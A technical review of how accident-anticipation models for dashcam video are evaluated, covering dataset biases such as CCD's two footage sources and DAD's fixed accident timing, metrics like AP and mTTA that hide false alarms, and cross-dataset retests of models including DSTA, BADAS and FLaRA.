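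DADA-2000 has a related problem in its time labels. The labelled danger period starts when the road user who will cause the accident first appears in the video. In fog, that road user appears later, so the period also starts later. Any score that counts only alarms within this period therefore leaves out the warning time lost to fog.

### Stored features in place of deleted videos

Researchers could make up for the shortage of bad-weather footage by adding simulated fog or rain to clear clips, but they would need the original video. Moura and colleagues note that the YouTube videos behind A3D's links are no longer available. The files still in circulation contain VGG-16 features that others computed before the videos disappeared. ROAR's noise test used A3D, so the noise was probably added to these feature vectors, unless Liu and colleagues had an old copy of the videos.

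A colour frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels holds about 2.8 million values. For each frame, the standard pipeline stores only 20 vectors, which hold about 82,000 numbers, or 3% as many. No program can reconstruct the original picture from them. To simulate fog, a researcher needs each pixel's brightness and its distance from the camera, and the stored file has neither. Drops on the glass, glare and compression also act on pixels, so researchers can't simulate them from the file either.

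This may be one reason why Gaussian noise, which can be added without the images, became the usual test. Deleting the vectors of road users with small bounding boxes would be somewhat more realistic, because it would imitate a detector that misses distant vehicles in fog. This would work only if the file also records each box's size, and it would still leave the whole-frame vector unchanged.

With only stored features, researchers can't run the tests most likely to lower a score obtained on clear footage, although the features don't raise the score themselves. Stored features also limit A3D to an old image network, because a newer model such as VideoMAE-V2 needs the video itself.

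### CCD's two sources

CCD takes its accident clips from YouTube and its normal driving clips from BDD100K, so a model could tell them apart by source without using the traffic. Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan describe the picture quality as mostly lower in the YouTube clips, and the type of camera or an overlaid caption could also reveal the source.

Something like this seems to happen on CCD. The 2016 model of Chan and colleagues has an AP of 48.1 on DAD, but on CCD Liu and colleagues list its AP as 98.7 and Karim and colleagues list it as 99.6. The earliest model in the usual comparison tables therefore left later ones almost no room to improve on CCD.

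Karim and colleagues investigated why the two datasets gave such different results. When they cut CCD down to the size of DAD, DSTA still scored 98.5, so the amount of data wasn't the reason. A single DSTA network trained on a mixture of the two scored 98.9 on CCD and 69.7 on DAD. When they trained on one dataset and tested on the other, AP fell to about 36 in both directions, close to chance. They attributed the gap to differences in traffic scenes and types of accident. In CCD, for example, the camera car is involved in 53.4% of the accidents, and the changes in the picture are large.

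That may be part of the answer, but it doesn't easily explain the warning times. DSTA's mTTA on CCD is 4.87 seconds, although by Karim and colleagues' own figures the average crash starts only 3.72 seconds into the clip. If they measured to the end of the five-second clip, the average first alarm came 0.13 seconds after the start, or about one frame in. The first frame seldom shows signs of a crash more than three seconds away, but it always shows the picture quality. This doesn't prove that the model relies on picture quality, because a model that scored all clips high from the beginning, and accident clips slightly higher later on, would get the same figures.

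*Cognitive Accident Prediction in Driving Scenes* (2022) gives a different explanation, that CCD's test set has 900 accident clips and no normal ones. But Karim and colleagues describe two normal clips for every accident, and the paper's own results also fit poorly with its explanation. If there were no normal clips, every alarm would be correct and any model would get an AP of 1 over clips, yet one model in the paper has 0.940. Three others have the same scores that Karim and colleagues list for the mixed test set.

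Mahmood, Jeong and Ryu (2023), in *A New Approach to Traffic Accident Anticipation With Geometric Features*, come closest to testing the shortcut directly. They conclude that the high AP and long warning times of earlier models came mainly from visual biases, and they add the geometry of road users to their own model so that it depends less on appearance. But Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan, who cite this work and exclude CCD because of the quality difference, still call that difference only the "likely" cause of the scores above 99, so the shortcut is best treated as a well-supported inference. Compressing the BDD100K clips until they match the YouTube ones, or training a model on only the first frame of each clip, could settle the matter with fairly little effort.

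*STAGNet* (Vipulananthan, Mohottala and colleagues, 2025) names A3D as another dataset with a quality bias, but whether it has one depends on the version. Guan and colleagues describe normal clips cut from the accident videos, which would rule out a difference in source. Liu and colleagues don't say where their 114 normal clips came from.

CCD's crash videos come from YouTube and its normal clips from BDD100K, so a model can score well by recognising the source of a clip. Such a model could keep its score in simulated rain, as it could under mild noise, which would make CCD unreliable for testing the effect of weather. Real weather might even become part of the shortcut. If snow is more common in the YouTube videos than in the BDD100K clips, a model can learn to associate snow with accidents.

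### Accidents that always come at frame 90

DAD avoids CCD's mistake because its accident clips and normal clips come from the same pool of 678 dashcam videos. But it introduces a different regularity, since each clip has 100 frames and, as *MsFIN* (2025) notes, every accident starts at frame 90.

A network with memory can learn roughly how much of a clip has gone by. This doesn't tell it which clips contain accidents, because the normal clips are equally long, but it can help the network avoid false alarms. A model that has learned to keep its output low for the first 70 frames has far fewer frames in which to raise a false alarm, and it misses no accidents by waiting. Real driving has no fixed starting point that would make this timing useful, since a crash may come after ten minutes or ten years.

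A model that relied on the fixed timing of accidents would warn late. Karim and colleagues' results on DAD are consistent with this. Their version of DSTA with the highest AP scores 72.3 with an mTTA of 1.50 seconds, while the version they chose for its long warnings scores 56.1 with an mTTA of 3.66 seconds. But the results are equally consistent with accidents simply getting easier to predict as they approach. Fixed timing plausibly affects the scores, though probably less than CCD's two sources do, and these results don't measure its effect. CCD avoids the problem by placing crashes at random times in its clips, and Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan did the same with their clips from DoTA and DADA-2000.

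Fixed timing could also distort a test of camera faults. If a tenth of the frames before the crash go missing, the accident appears at the 81st frame the model receives instead of the 90th. Any drop in the score would then reflect both the lost evidence and the shift in timing, a cue that exists only in the dataset.

### Accidents that don't involve the camera car

A driver mainly needs warnings about collisions that involve their own car. For the first BADAS paper, Goldshmidt and colleagues watched the accidents in four test sets and recorded whether the car with the dashcam was involved. They left out a few clips in which the collision came within the first two seconds.

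| Test set | Accidents | Without the camera car | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAD | 163 | 150 | 92% |
| DoTA | 582 | 255 | 44% |
| DADA-2000 | 126 | 51 | 40% |
| Nexar | 672 | 0 | 0% |

The people who did this count work for Nexar, whose own dataset comes out best because its makers accepted only accidents that involve the camera car. But other teams report similar figures for DAD. Karim and colleagues put the share of accidents that don't involve the camera car at 90%, and Vipulananthan and colleagues at more than 90%. The figure for DADA-2000 is based on only 126 clips. Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan found 938 accidents involving the camera car among the roughly 2,000 in the full dataset, which would make the share without it about 53%.

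DAD matters most here because so many researchers have used it. *Vision-Based Collision Warning Systems with Deep Learning*, a 2025 review, lists DAD for six of the 15 learned methods it covers, more than any other dataset. DAD covers a narrow range of crashes, 58.2% of which involve motorcycles. Nexar excludes motorcycles, bicycles and pedestrians, and includes only impacts to the front of the car.

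Karim and colleagues think accidents between other vehicles make DAD harder, because the vehicles are often far away and in view only briefly. But these accidents also make a model's score look more useful than it is. Suppose a model ranked all 150 of them in DAD's test set above every normal clip, and all 13 accidents involving the camera car below every normal clip. Its AP would be 0.95, well above the published scores, even though it would never warn a driver of their own collision.

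A crash between other vehicles can block the road ahead or start a pile-up, and Guan and colleagues count protection from such effects among the aims of anticipation. Goldshmidt and colleagues therefore go a little too far when they call these accidents irrelevant to the driver's safety. But drivers will soon stop trusting a system that sounds the same alarm for a scrape two lanes away as for an imminent frontal collision.

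The mix of accidents in a dataset also affects how much fog would lower a model's score. Fog hides distant vehicles first, so on DAD it would mostly hide crashes between other road users, and AP would probably fall sharply. On Nexar, the danger is in front of the camera car and near it by the end of the clip, so the same fog might lower AP much less. A fog result from one dataset would therefore not carry over to the other, even for the same model.

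### Datasets with no normal driving

DADA-2000 and DoTA contain only accident videos, so researchers have to make their own normal clips. Goldshmidt and colleagues took the first four seconds of videos in which people saw no danger until at least 4.5 seconds after the start, which gave them 38 normal clips for DADA-2000 and 40 for DoTA. Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan cut five-second clips from the part of each video before the accident and obtained 1,361 for DADA-2000 and 745 for DoTA. They also kept all clips from one video together when they divided the data, so that no model was tested on a drive it had trained on.

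This way of making normal clips is an advantage in weather tests. The accident and normal clips come from the same camera in much the same weather, so a model can't use picture quality or rain to distinguish them.

The task may still be too easy. Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan ran VAGNet on four datasets, first with its usual video network and then with VGG-16, which processes one image at a time.

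| Dataset | Origin of the normal clips | Chance AP | VAGNet | VAGNet with VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoTA | earlier in the accident videos | 50 | 96.7 | 88.7 |
| DADA-2000 | earlier in the accident videos | 41 | 97.8 | 83.6 |
| Nexar | separate recordings | 50 | 81.3 | 62.9 |
| DAD | same pool of dashcam videos | 35 | 78.0 | 54.8 |

On DoTA, even the version with VGG-16 scores higher than the full model does on Nexar. Two differences between the datasets could explain this, but their effects can't be separated in this comparison. First, normal clips from DoTA and DADA-2000 stop before anything starts to go wrong, whereas sudden braking or acceleration triggers Nexar's recordings, so many of its normal clips contain a jolt that a model could misclassify as an emergency. Second, Nexar's test clips end at least half a second before the event, while the accident clips in DoTA and DADA-2000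 run up to the accident.

Easy normal clips raise AP in any weather, and they provide little evidence about false alarms in rain. To find out whether a wet windscreen causes false alarms, researchers need many hours of uneventful driving in the rain, but footage cut from accident videos provides only seconds at a time. If one in ten of Goldshmidt and colleagues' 40 normal clips from DoTA were rainy, the false alarm rate in rain would be based on four clips totalling 16 seconds.

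## How the usual scores hide false alarms

The highest AP that Karim and colleagues report for a single DSTA network on DAD is 72.3. To catch 80% of the accidents, that network raises false alarms in half of all normal clips. They don't report this figure, but it follows from their precision of 46.6% at 80% recall. DAD's test set has 165 accident clips, so 80% recall means 132 correct alarms. At 46.6% precision, there are 283 alarms in total, so the other 151 come from the 301 normal clips. AP averages over every threshold, so readers can't calculate a false alarm rate from it, and mTTA can get longer as false alarms become more frequent.

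### Long warnings from a constant alarm

The Predict and Resist model without its main loss function is an extreme case, with no skill on CCD but the longest possible warning time. Liu and colleagues themselves say that a higher mTTA is not necessarily better.

DSTA behaved similarly in Karim and colleagues' tests across datasets. Its AP fell close to chance, but its mTTA was 4.98 seconds on CCD and 4.99 on DAD. Accidents in DAD begin 4.5 seconds into the clip, so 4.99 seconds can't be a real warning time.

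A constant alarm may also explain an odd result on A3D. Liu and colleagues made the penalty for wrong decisions ten times larger and described the resulting model as overly cautious. A cautious model should warn late, but this one had an mTTA of 4.92 seconds, the longest of any setting they tried. Its AP of 91.2 was the lowest, and less than a point above chance. With so few normal clips, the easiest way to avoid penalties is to predict an accident every time.

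Rescaling a model's scores also changes mTTA, even though the model gets no better or worse at recognising danger. If the score rises steadily from 0 at the start of a clip to 1 at the collision four seconds later, it reaches a threshold *a* after 4*a* seconds. That leaves a warning of 4(1 − *a*) seconds, so mTTA, the average over all thresholds, is 2 seconds. Taking the square root of every score in every clip, so that 0.25 becomes 0.5, keeps the clips in the same order, so AP and AUC don't change. But the score now reaches *a* after 4*a*² seconds, and mTTA rises to 2.67 seconds. Squaring the original scores would cut it to 1.33 seconds.

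Some researchers average the warning time only over the accidents a model catches, which can favour a weaker model. The smallest version of the 2026 BADAS model caught 85.5% of events in advance, with an average warning of 1.46 seconds. The largest caught 91.3%, with an average of 1.31 seconds. Goldshmidt and colleagues attribute the difference to harder events that only the larger model catches and that allow little warning.

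That can't be the whole explanation. If the larger model catches every event the smaller one does, and gives no warning time on the extra events, its average would still be 0.855 × 1.46 / 0.913 = 1.37 seconds. It must therefore warn later in some events that both models catch. The larger model's false alarm rate on the Nexar test clips is 4.6%, against 12.2% for the smaller one, so part of the smaller model's longer warning time may come from raising alarms too readily.

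Recent papers still use mTTA as a main result. Vipulananthan and Chitraranjan write that a larger value means a model is better at warning early, and *NSF-HRPT* (2026) reports it alongside AP on DAD and CCD.

Bad weather makes this a practical problem, because warning times would look better if rain raised every score. Guan and colleagues sorted CCD clips by lighting and road surface, and found slightly longer warnings at night and on wet or icy roads than in normal conditions. They conclude that their model identifies high-risk factors earlier, but it may give a higher score whenever the road is wet, regardless of the traffic.

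Their failed example in poor light supports the second explanation. They report that the clip scored high because of the adverse conditions, even though the model had not detected what the vehicles were doing. The false alarm rate on normal clips from the same conditions would help separate the two explanations, but they compare only warning times.

### Two versions of the same model

Researchers can save a copy of a network, called a checkpoint, after each pass through the training data. Karim and colleagues plotted AP against mTTA for DSTA's checkpoints on DAD and found a steep trade-off. The checkpoint with the longest warnings had an mTTA of 3.75 seconds but an AP of only 53.7, while the checkpoint with the highest AP had an mTTA of 1.50 seconds.

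Papers often report two versions of a network, a "balanced" model and a "best AP" model. Guan and colleagues list both for several networks on DAD, including the later GSC and AccNet.

| Model | Balanced: AP | Balanced: mTTA (s) | Best AP: AP | Best AP: mTTA (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues' 2016 model | 48.1 | 1.34 | 63.5 | 1.67 |
| UString (Bao and colleagues) | 53.7 | 3.53 | 68.4 | 1.63 |
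| DSTA | 56.1 | 3.66 | 72.3 | 1.52 |
| GSC | 60.4 | 2.55 | 68.9 | 1.33 |
| AccNet | 60.8 | 3.58 | 70.1 | 1.73 |

For the last four models, choosing the version with the higher AP cuts the warning time by about half. The other versions are called "balanced", but DSTA's loses 44% of the model's margin over chance to gain about two seconds of mTTA, and the 2016 model's is worse on both AP and mTTA.

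The choice of which version of a model to report can change within a single table. For DAD, Bao and colleagues report the version from the end of training, to match earlier papers, but for A3D and CCD they report the version with the best AP. Their ablations on DAD start from an AP of 72.2, although the AP in their main results is 53.7.

DAD also has no separate validation set. If researchers pick the best of several dozen checkpoints by AP on the test clips, some of its lead over the others will be luck. Karim and colleagues don't say how they picked their best checkpoint, but they used the test set to choose the thresholds for a method that combines two models.

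Two teams could therefore test "DSTA in fog" with versions of the model whose warning times differ by two seconds in clear weather. The performance loss each team measured would depend on its version as well as on the fog.

### Scoring under a false alarm limit

Zhao and colleagues designed a protocol that a constant alarm can't exploit. It makes three changes:

- Only thresholds that keep the false alarm rate below a limit, normally 10%, count towards the scores.
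- Warning time counts only from the moment when annotators first saw signs of the accident. An earlier alarm is a false alarm, and a missed accident has a warning time of zero.
- Recall is measured separately on footage from 0.5 to 1.0, 1.0 to 1.5 and 1.5 to 2.0 seconds before the accident.

The second change deals with lucky alarms. Under the old method, a model that reacted to a harmless car would get credit for a long warning if an unrelated accident followed three seconds later. Under the new method, no model can average more than 1.86 seconds of warning on CAP or 1.66 seconds on the DADA-2000 part of MM-AU, because those are the average gaps between the first signs of an accident and the accident itself. The limit on false alarms deals with constant alarms, since a model that gives every clip the same score sounds an alarm in either all the normal clips or none.

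The table shows how their own model performed as they tightened the limit. Recall is again averaged within the limit, and random guessing would score 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005, from the loosest limit to the tightest.

| Dataset | False alarm limit | Recall 0.5 s ahead | Recall 1.0 s ahead | Recall 1.5 s ahead | mTTA (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP | none | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 1.59 |
| CAP | 10% | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.86 |
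| CAP | 1% | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.44 |
| DADA-2000 | none | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 1.43 |
| DADA-2000 | 10% | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| DADA-2000 | 1% | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.52 |

With no limit on false alarms, the model's warning time on CAP is 85% of the longest possible. A 10% limit cuts this time by nearly half, and a 1% limit by almost three quarters. Under the strictest limit, the model catches only about 2% of accidents a second and a half before the crash, though this is still better than chance. Zhao and colleagues conclude that its early predictions are often spurious and those just before the crash are more reliable.

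The newer model from Hicsonmez and colleagues loses less warning time as the limit on false alarms tightens. Its mTTA on CAP is 1.82 seconds with no limit, 1.13 at 10% and 0.82 at 1%. At the 1% limit, its recall half a second ahead is 0.50, compared with 0.34 for Zhao and colleagues' model, but its recall a second and a half ahead is only 0.03. The comparison is approximate because Hicsonmez and colleagues took the older scores from the earlier paper, and the two teams describe different splits between training and test videos.

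The protocol depends on when annotators think the danger begins. Zhao and colleagues found that, in four example clips, two labels came too early and one came too late. Hicsonmez and colleagues point out that the normal footage used for the recall scores comes from a narrow period before the danger appears. A model could raise false alarms earlier in the drive and keep the same score.

They propose a Separation Score to cover the whole video. It takes the model's average output before the danger appears, *s*₁, and after it, *s*₂, and combines them:

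S = (1 − *s*₁ + *s*₂) / 2

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always outputs 0 or always outputs 1 scores 0.5. On CAP, the proposed model's output averages 0.34 before the danger and 0.79 after it, for a score of 0.72. With ordinary training, the averages are 0.42 and 0.81, and the score is 0.69.

This score penalizes a model whose output is high throughout normal driving, but it penalizes brief false alarms only slightly. If the output jumps from 0 to 1 for one second in ten seconds of normal driving, *s*₁ rises by 0.1 and the score falls by only 0.05, although the driver has heard a false alarm.

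### Whether a model could see danger before people do

For the first BADAS paper, Goldshmidt and colleagues had ten annotators with defensive driving certificates watch 726 collisions involving the camera car and mark when they would have started to react. The median mark was 1.70 seconds before impact, and 90% fell between 0.70 and 3.47 seconds.

With the alarm set at 80% confidence, DSTA's median warning came 7.5 seconds before the collision and UString's came 6.2 seconds before, with some alarms as early as 14 seconds. The median for BADAS-Open, the public version of BADAS, was 3.0 seconds. Goldshmidt and colleagues call this figure realistic, but it is well above the human median. They suggest alerts more than 3.47 seconds ahead are probably reactions to normal variations in traffic.

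A machine might detect danger before people do. It processes the whole picture in every frame, and it could pick up a slow drift or a slight change in speed that a person would miss. Human alert times alone can't rule this out, and Zhao and colleagues' protocol would wrongly count a correct early alarm of this kind as false.

A model that could foresee collisions several seconds ahead should raise alarms at that range much more often than it does in ordinary traffic filmed by the same cameras. Existing results offer little support for this. When Zhao and colleagues trained and tested DSTA on CAP with a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate, its average recall 1.5 seconds ahead was 0.19. Chance would give 0.05, so the model does detect some early signs of danger, but its mTTA under the same limit was only 0.80 seconds. It is hard to attribute a median warning of 7.5 seconds to superior foresight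 when the model usually misses the danger at 1.5 seconds.

Researchers could also test what triggers an early alarm by covering, in the footage, the road user who later causes the collision. A genuine warning should then disappear, while an alarm caused by rain or dense traffic should continue. *NSF-HRPT* addresses a related question with its localisation measure, the share of highlighted objects that are involved in the accident.

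Goldshmidt and colleagues tested whether the point that the 2026 version of BADAS attends to most lies inside the region annotators marked as dangerous. It did in 52% of clips for the largest model and 72% for a smaller one, compared with 11.5% by chance. Running the same test on only the earliest alarms would show whether the model was already attending to the right road user.

### False alarms per hour of driving

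An hour of driving contains 720 five-second windows. If each behaves like an independent normal clip from DAD or CCD, a false alarm rate of 1% means about 7 false alarms an hour, and 10% means 72. The DSTA network described at the start of this section would produce about 360 false alarms an hour while catching 80% of accidents.

Accidents are much rarer in those windows than in the clips of a test set. Suppose someone drives for an hour a day and has one collision a year, a very bad record. About one window in 263,000 would then contain an accident. For a model that catches every accident, the table compares this driver with CCD, where a third of the clips contain accidents.

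| False alarm rate | Precision on CCD's mix of clips | Precision for this driver | False alarms per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | 0.04% | about 2,600 |
| 10% | 83% | 0.004% | about 26,000 |

A safer driver would get even lower precision, because halving the collision rate also halves precision. Multiplying an official crash rate per mile by the average speed gives collisions per hour, which can replace the rate in the example. At 30 miles an hour, the driver in the example has a collision about every 11,000 miles.

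Warnings of near-collisions are useful too, so they could also be counted as correct. If the driver also had 20 near-collisions a year and the model caught them all, precision at a 1% false alarm rate would rise to 0.8%, and more than 99% of alarms would still be false.

The number of false alarms per hour depends on the length of the windows. Zhao and colleagues describe the normal samples for their recall scores as half-second segments. If these segments were independent, a 10% false alarm rate would mean 720 false alarms an hour, or 12 a minute, and they consider one a minute unacceptable. Even with five-second windows, their usual 10% limit would allow 1.2 a minute.

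In practice, though, false alarms are not independent. A parked lorry might trigger false alarms in ten segments in a row, which the driver would hear as one long alarm. A wet windscreen might cause most of a month's false alarms in a single hour.

Counting separate alarm events over continuous driving avoids the problem of window length. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) does this for programs that monitor a self-driving car's planned path, and compares them at 0.5, 1 and 2 false alarms a minute. The paper notes that its 50 minutes of test driving are too short to measure a rate suitable for real use, such as one false alarm an hour.

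CCD's 600 normal test clips also add up to only 50 minutes. A model that raised no false alarms in them could still have a true rate of three an hour, because at that rate it would have an 8% chance of raising none in 50 minutes. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one an hour takes about three hours of driving without a false alarm, and showing that it is below one in 100 hours takes about 300 hours. To support the same claim about rain, all of those hours would have to be driven in rain.

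## Retesting the models on footage they were not built for

A model that has learned to recognise CCD's two sources, or the fixed timing of DAD's accidents, should lose that advantage on footage from elsewhere. In the first BADAS paper, Goldshmidt and colleagues ran this kind of test to compare two versions of BADAS with DSTA and UString, the strongest older models with public code. They counted only collisions that involved the camera car. They had trained BADAS-Open on Nexar's 1,500 public videos and BADAS-1.0 on 40,000 of the company's own.

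They also ran a simple forward collision warning program, which detects vehicles and lanes and sounds an alarm when an object comes within a set distance. The 2025 paper presents it as an industrial system, but it is an open-source project that Goldshmidt and colleagues describe as non-commercial in the BADAS-2.0 paper.

Each cell gives AP, AUC and mTTA in seconds. The chance column gives the average AP and AUC of a random ranking.

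| Test set | Chance | DSTA | UString | Collision warning program | BADAS-Open | BADAS-1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAD | 0.06 / 0.50 | 0.06 / 0.59 / 2.9 | 0.06 / 0.61 / 2.4 | 0.11 / 0.69 / 2.0 | 0.66 / 0.87 / 2.7 | 0.94 / 0.99 / 2.7 |
| DADA-2000 | 0.68 / 0.50 | 0.74 / 0.60 / 6.5 | 0.69 / 0.57 / 5.3 | 0.77 / 0.78 / 3.8 | 0.87 / 0.77 / 4.3 | 0.90 / 0.87 / 4.6 |
| DoTA | 0.89 / 0.50 | 0.92 / 0.55 / 4.8 | 0.90 / 0.54 / 4.3 | 0.94 / 0.69 / 3.0 | 0.94 / 0.70 / 4.0 | 0.95 / 0.72 / 4.0 |
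| Nexar | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.53 / 0.54 / 9.8 | 0.48 / 0.48 / 9.1 | 0.58 / 0.64 / 8.7 | 0.86 / 0.88 / 4.9 | 0.91 / 0.91 / 3.9 |

On Nexar's balanced test set of 1,344 clips, DSTA and UString did about as well as guessing. The clips come from only 568 videos, so a model without skill could easily get an AUC between 0.45 and 0.55. The two models' scores on the other sets could also be due to chance, though seven of their eight AUCs are above 0.5, which may reflect a little skill.

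On Nexar, the models raised the alarm 9 to 10 seconds before the event. The event comes 10.9 seconds into the average clip, so the alarm usually sounded within the first two seconds.

BADAS-Open's lead is much less consistent. It is far ahead of every other system except BADAS-1.0 on Nexar, but on DADA-2000 and DoTA its AUC is within 0.01 of the simple warning program's, even though that program was not trained on any crashes.

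BADAS-Open is far ahead on DAD too, but that test includes only 13 accidents. If a model ranked 12 of them above every normal clip and the last one below every normal clip, its AP would fall from 1.0 to 0.93. The 2025 paper also gives two sizes for this test, 116 clips in one table and 314 in another. The larger is probably right, because with 116 clips, chance AP would be about 0.15, and DSTA's AP of 0.06 would be hard to reconcile with its AUC above 0.5.

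Nexar sells dashcams, built the largest test set and trained the winning model, so an outside check was worth having. A second team has since done one.

### Why the older models failed

DSTA does have some skill on footage like its training data. Hicsonmez and colleagues list CAP results for a version trained on that dataset. Half a second before the crash, its average recall is 0.386 at false-alarm rates up to 10%, compared with 0.05 for guessing. So DSTA fails on Nexar at least partly because its skill doesn't transfer to different footage.

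The comparison can't show what caused this, because so much changed at once:

- **The task.** The older models learned to spot any visible accident, and the test counted only those of the camera car.
- **The place.** DAD was filmed in Taiwan, and Moura and colleagues collected Nexar's clips in the United States.
- **The weather.** According to *Learning from the Unseen* (2026), DAD shows subtropical streets without snow, while CCD shows mainly open roads in temperate regions.
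- **The picture.** The cameras, mounting positions and compression all differ.

The frame rate may also matter. In *FLaRA*, Caselli, Trinci and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with versions of DSTA and UString trained on CCD, and fed them Nexar's video at its original rate. CCD clips run at 10 frames a second and Nexar's at about 30, so traffic moves only about a third as far between frames as it did in the training clips. Sampling the Nexar clips at 10 frames a second would have removed this difference.

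Training on CCD itself hurts performance on Nexar, because a model that relies on CCD's differences in picture quality cannot use them when every clip comes from Nexar's cameras. In this second test, AUC on Nexar was 0.455 for DSTA and 0.410 for UString. UString's AUC is too far below 0.5 to be due to chance. It scored the normal clip above the accident clip in 59% of pairs, so it was responding to something in the footage other than danger.

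Rain or glare may have contributed to these failures, but neither paper breaks down its results on Nexar's clips by the weather and lighting labels that Moura and colleagues collected. The result is evidence that these models don't transfer, but it doesn't measure how sensitive they are to weather.

### An outside retest of BADAS

Caselli and colleagues, from the University of Florence and the fleet-tracking company Verizon Connect, built their own model, FLaRA. It starts from the same video network as BADAS and trains on the same 1,500 Nexar videos. Unlike BADAS, FLaRA forecasts the feature vectors of the next two seconds of video, then estimates the risk from that forecast alone. It is also trained to match its forecast to the features of the frames that actually followed.

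The table compares the published results for BADAS-Open with the second team's results for the public BADAS model. Each cell gives AP and AUC.

| Test set | BADAS-Open, first paper | BADAS, outside retest | FLaRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nexar | 0.86 / 0.88 | 0.852 / 0.851 | 0.866 / 0.873 |
| DAD | 0.66 / 0.87 | 0.489 / 0.925 | 0.673 / 0.936 |
| DADA-2000 | 0.87 / 0.77 | 0.980 / 0.950 | 0.973 / 0.932 |
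| DoTA | 0.94 / 0.70 | 0.987 / 0.906 | 0.988 / 0.900 |

The retest confirms the result on Nexar, which largely resolves the concern about the company testing its own model. On other datasets, the two papers disagree badly. On DoTA, BADAS's AUC went from 0.70, which is only slightly useful, to 0.906, which is very good. Both teams used the same accidents and the same method for making normal clips, so the difference probably comes from how they ran and scored the model.

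The warning times support the same conclusion. BADAS needs two seconds of video before it can give a score, and the average DAD collision comes 3.0 seconds into the clip, which leaves about one second for a warning. Yet the first paper reports 2.7 seconds, while Caselli and colleagues, who time the alarm from the last frame the model has seen, report 0.8 seconds.

Clip length could have helped BADAS in the retest. Each clip's score is the highest the model gives at any point, so longer clips have more chances of a high score. The normal clips from DADA-2000 last four seconds, while the accident clips run for an average of 6.8 seconds before the collision. Excluding the first two seconds of each clip, a model that scored every moment at random would rank the accident clip above the normal one about 70% of the time. Real scores change slowly, which weakens the effect, and DSTA's AUC on DADA-2000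 was only 0.525 with the same scoring. Clip length therefore can't explain most of BADAS's AUC of 0.95, but cutting all clips to the same length would show how much it adds.

FLaRA scores slightly higher than BADAS on Nexar, and the gap is larger for earlier predictions, rising from 1.3 points of AUC at half a second before the event to 5.4 points at 1.5 seconds before. The two score about the same on DADA-2000 and DoTA.

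Two models that perform about equally well on the footage they were built for can perform quite differently on other footage. When Caselli and colleagues trained FLaRA without requiring its forecasts to match the real future, AP dropped only from 0.866 to 0.855 on Nexar, but from 0.673 to 0.256 on DAD. With 13 accidents, the size of the DAD drop is unreliable, even averaged over three training runs, but AUC also fell, from 0.936 to 0.880.

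Caselli and colleagues emphasize the DAD result because its mix of clips "closely mirrors the real-world rarity of collisions". But one in 24 of those clips shows an accident, which is thousands of times the rate in clips of ordinary driving.

### From CAP to DADA-2000 and Nexar

Hicsonmez and colleagues tested transfer in the other direction, training their progressive risk model on CAP's 8,959 training videos and running it on DADA-2000 and Nexar without further training. The scores are again average recall within the 10% limit on false alarms.

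| Test set | Seconds ahead | Trained on CAP only | Also trained for this test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DADA-2000 | mean | 0.464 | 0.440 |
| Nexar | 0.5 | 0.529 | 0.611 |
| Nexar | 1.0 | 0.336 | 0.572 |
| Nexar | 1.5 | 0.218 | 0.369 |
| Nexar | mean | 0.361 | 0.510 |

For DADA-2000, the last column shows results for a model trained on that dataset's own 1,771 videos. The CAP model, trained on five times as much footage, beat it, so the amount of footage mattered more than whether it came from the dataset being tested. However, the two datasets are closely related, since both belong to MM-AU and share its labelling.

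For Nexar, the last column gives results for a model trained on CAP and then on Nexar. Without the training on Nexar, the model loses about a third of its margin over chance on average. The loss is slight half a second before the event but 45% at one second, so it is worst for the early warnings, which a driver needs most. Hicsonmez and colleagues describe the loss as slight and suggest differences in geography, camera set-up and traffic as the cause.

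A model trained only on CAP still does far better than guessing on Nexar, whereas DSTA and UString did not. Newer video networks seem to apply part of what they learn to unfamiliar footage, but the results can't be compared directly because the training sets and scores differ.

### Alarms before drivers take over

Wang, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Observe Before You Alert*, collected 221 clips from cars with assisted driving switched on. In each clip, the driver took over because of a hazard, whether or not a crash followed. Their model, VLALERT, builds on a vision-language model and can wait for more footage before deciding whether to raise an alarm. They had trained it on Nexar, DoTA, DAD and DADA-2000, and kept its alarm settings fixed for the new clips.

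VLALERT raised an alarm in the five seconds before the takeover in 88.7% of clips. A BADAS-style model that the researchers trained themselves, keeping its video network frozen, did so in 74.2%, and three other trained networks did so in about half.

Those apparently good transfer figures depend on how often the model sounds an alarm when nothing is wrong. Wang, Li and Zhou scored each second of held-out video from the four training datasets separately. VLALERT's AUC was 0.689, and its precision, F1 and balanced accuracy together imply that its alarm was on during about 41% of the seconds when it should have been off. If seconds were independent, a model with that false-alarm rate would raise an alarm in 93% of all five-second stretches, whether or not there was a hazard.

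The true figure would be lower, because seconds aren't independent and VLALERT suppresses alarms that last only one second. But all 221 clips lead up to a takeover, and without a matching set of uneventful drives, there is no way to tell whether a warning was well timed only by chance.

### Scores in rain, snow and fog

Of these retests, only the one in the BADAS-2.0 paper splits its results by weather. The paper introduces a test of 888 nine-second clips in ten groups of rare or difficult situations, three of which are rain, snow and fog. None of the groups covers night, glare, a dirty lens or a camera fault.

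BADAS-2.0 anticipated 94.6% of the events in rain and all of those in snow and fog, with an AUC of 1.000 in all three conditions. These are the best published results for accident anticipation in bad weather, but they come from very few events. Recall varies across model sizes in steps of 2.7 points in rain, 4 in snow and about 7 in fog, which implies roughly 37, 25 and 14 events. A model that catches all 14 fog events could still miss almost one in five in the long run.

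How the clips were selected for the test matters more. Goldshmidt and colleagues ran BADAS-1.0 over millions of unlabelled drives and sent the clips it scored as risky to human annotators. They also searched Nexar's map database for situations such as fog or animals on the road. The first method misses any collision in fog that BADAS-1.0 did not score as risky. This may partly explain BADAS-1.0's perfect score in fog.

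The selection wasn't complete, because BADAS-1.0 anticipated only 66.1% of animal events and 68.8% of collisions with infrastructure. Still, a fair test of the models in fog would start from collisions found some other way, such as through insurance claims or the camera's impact sensor.

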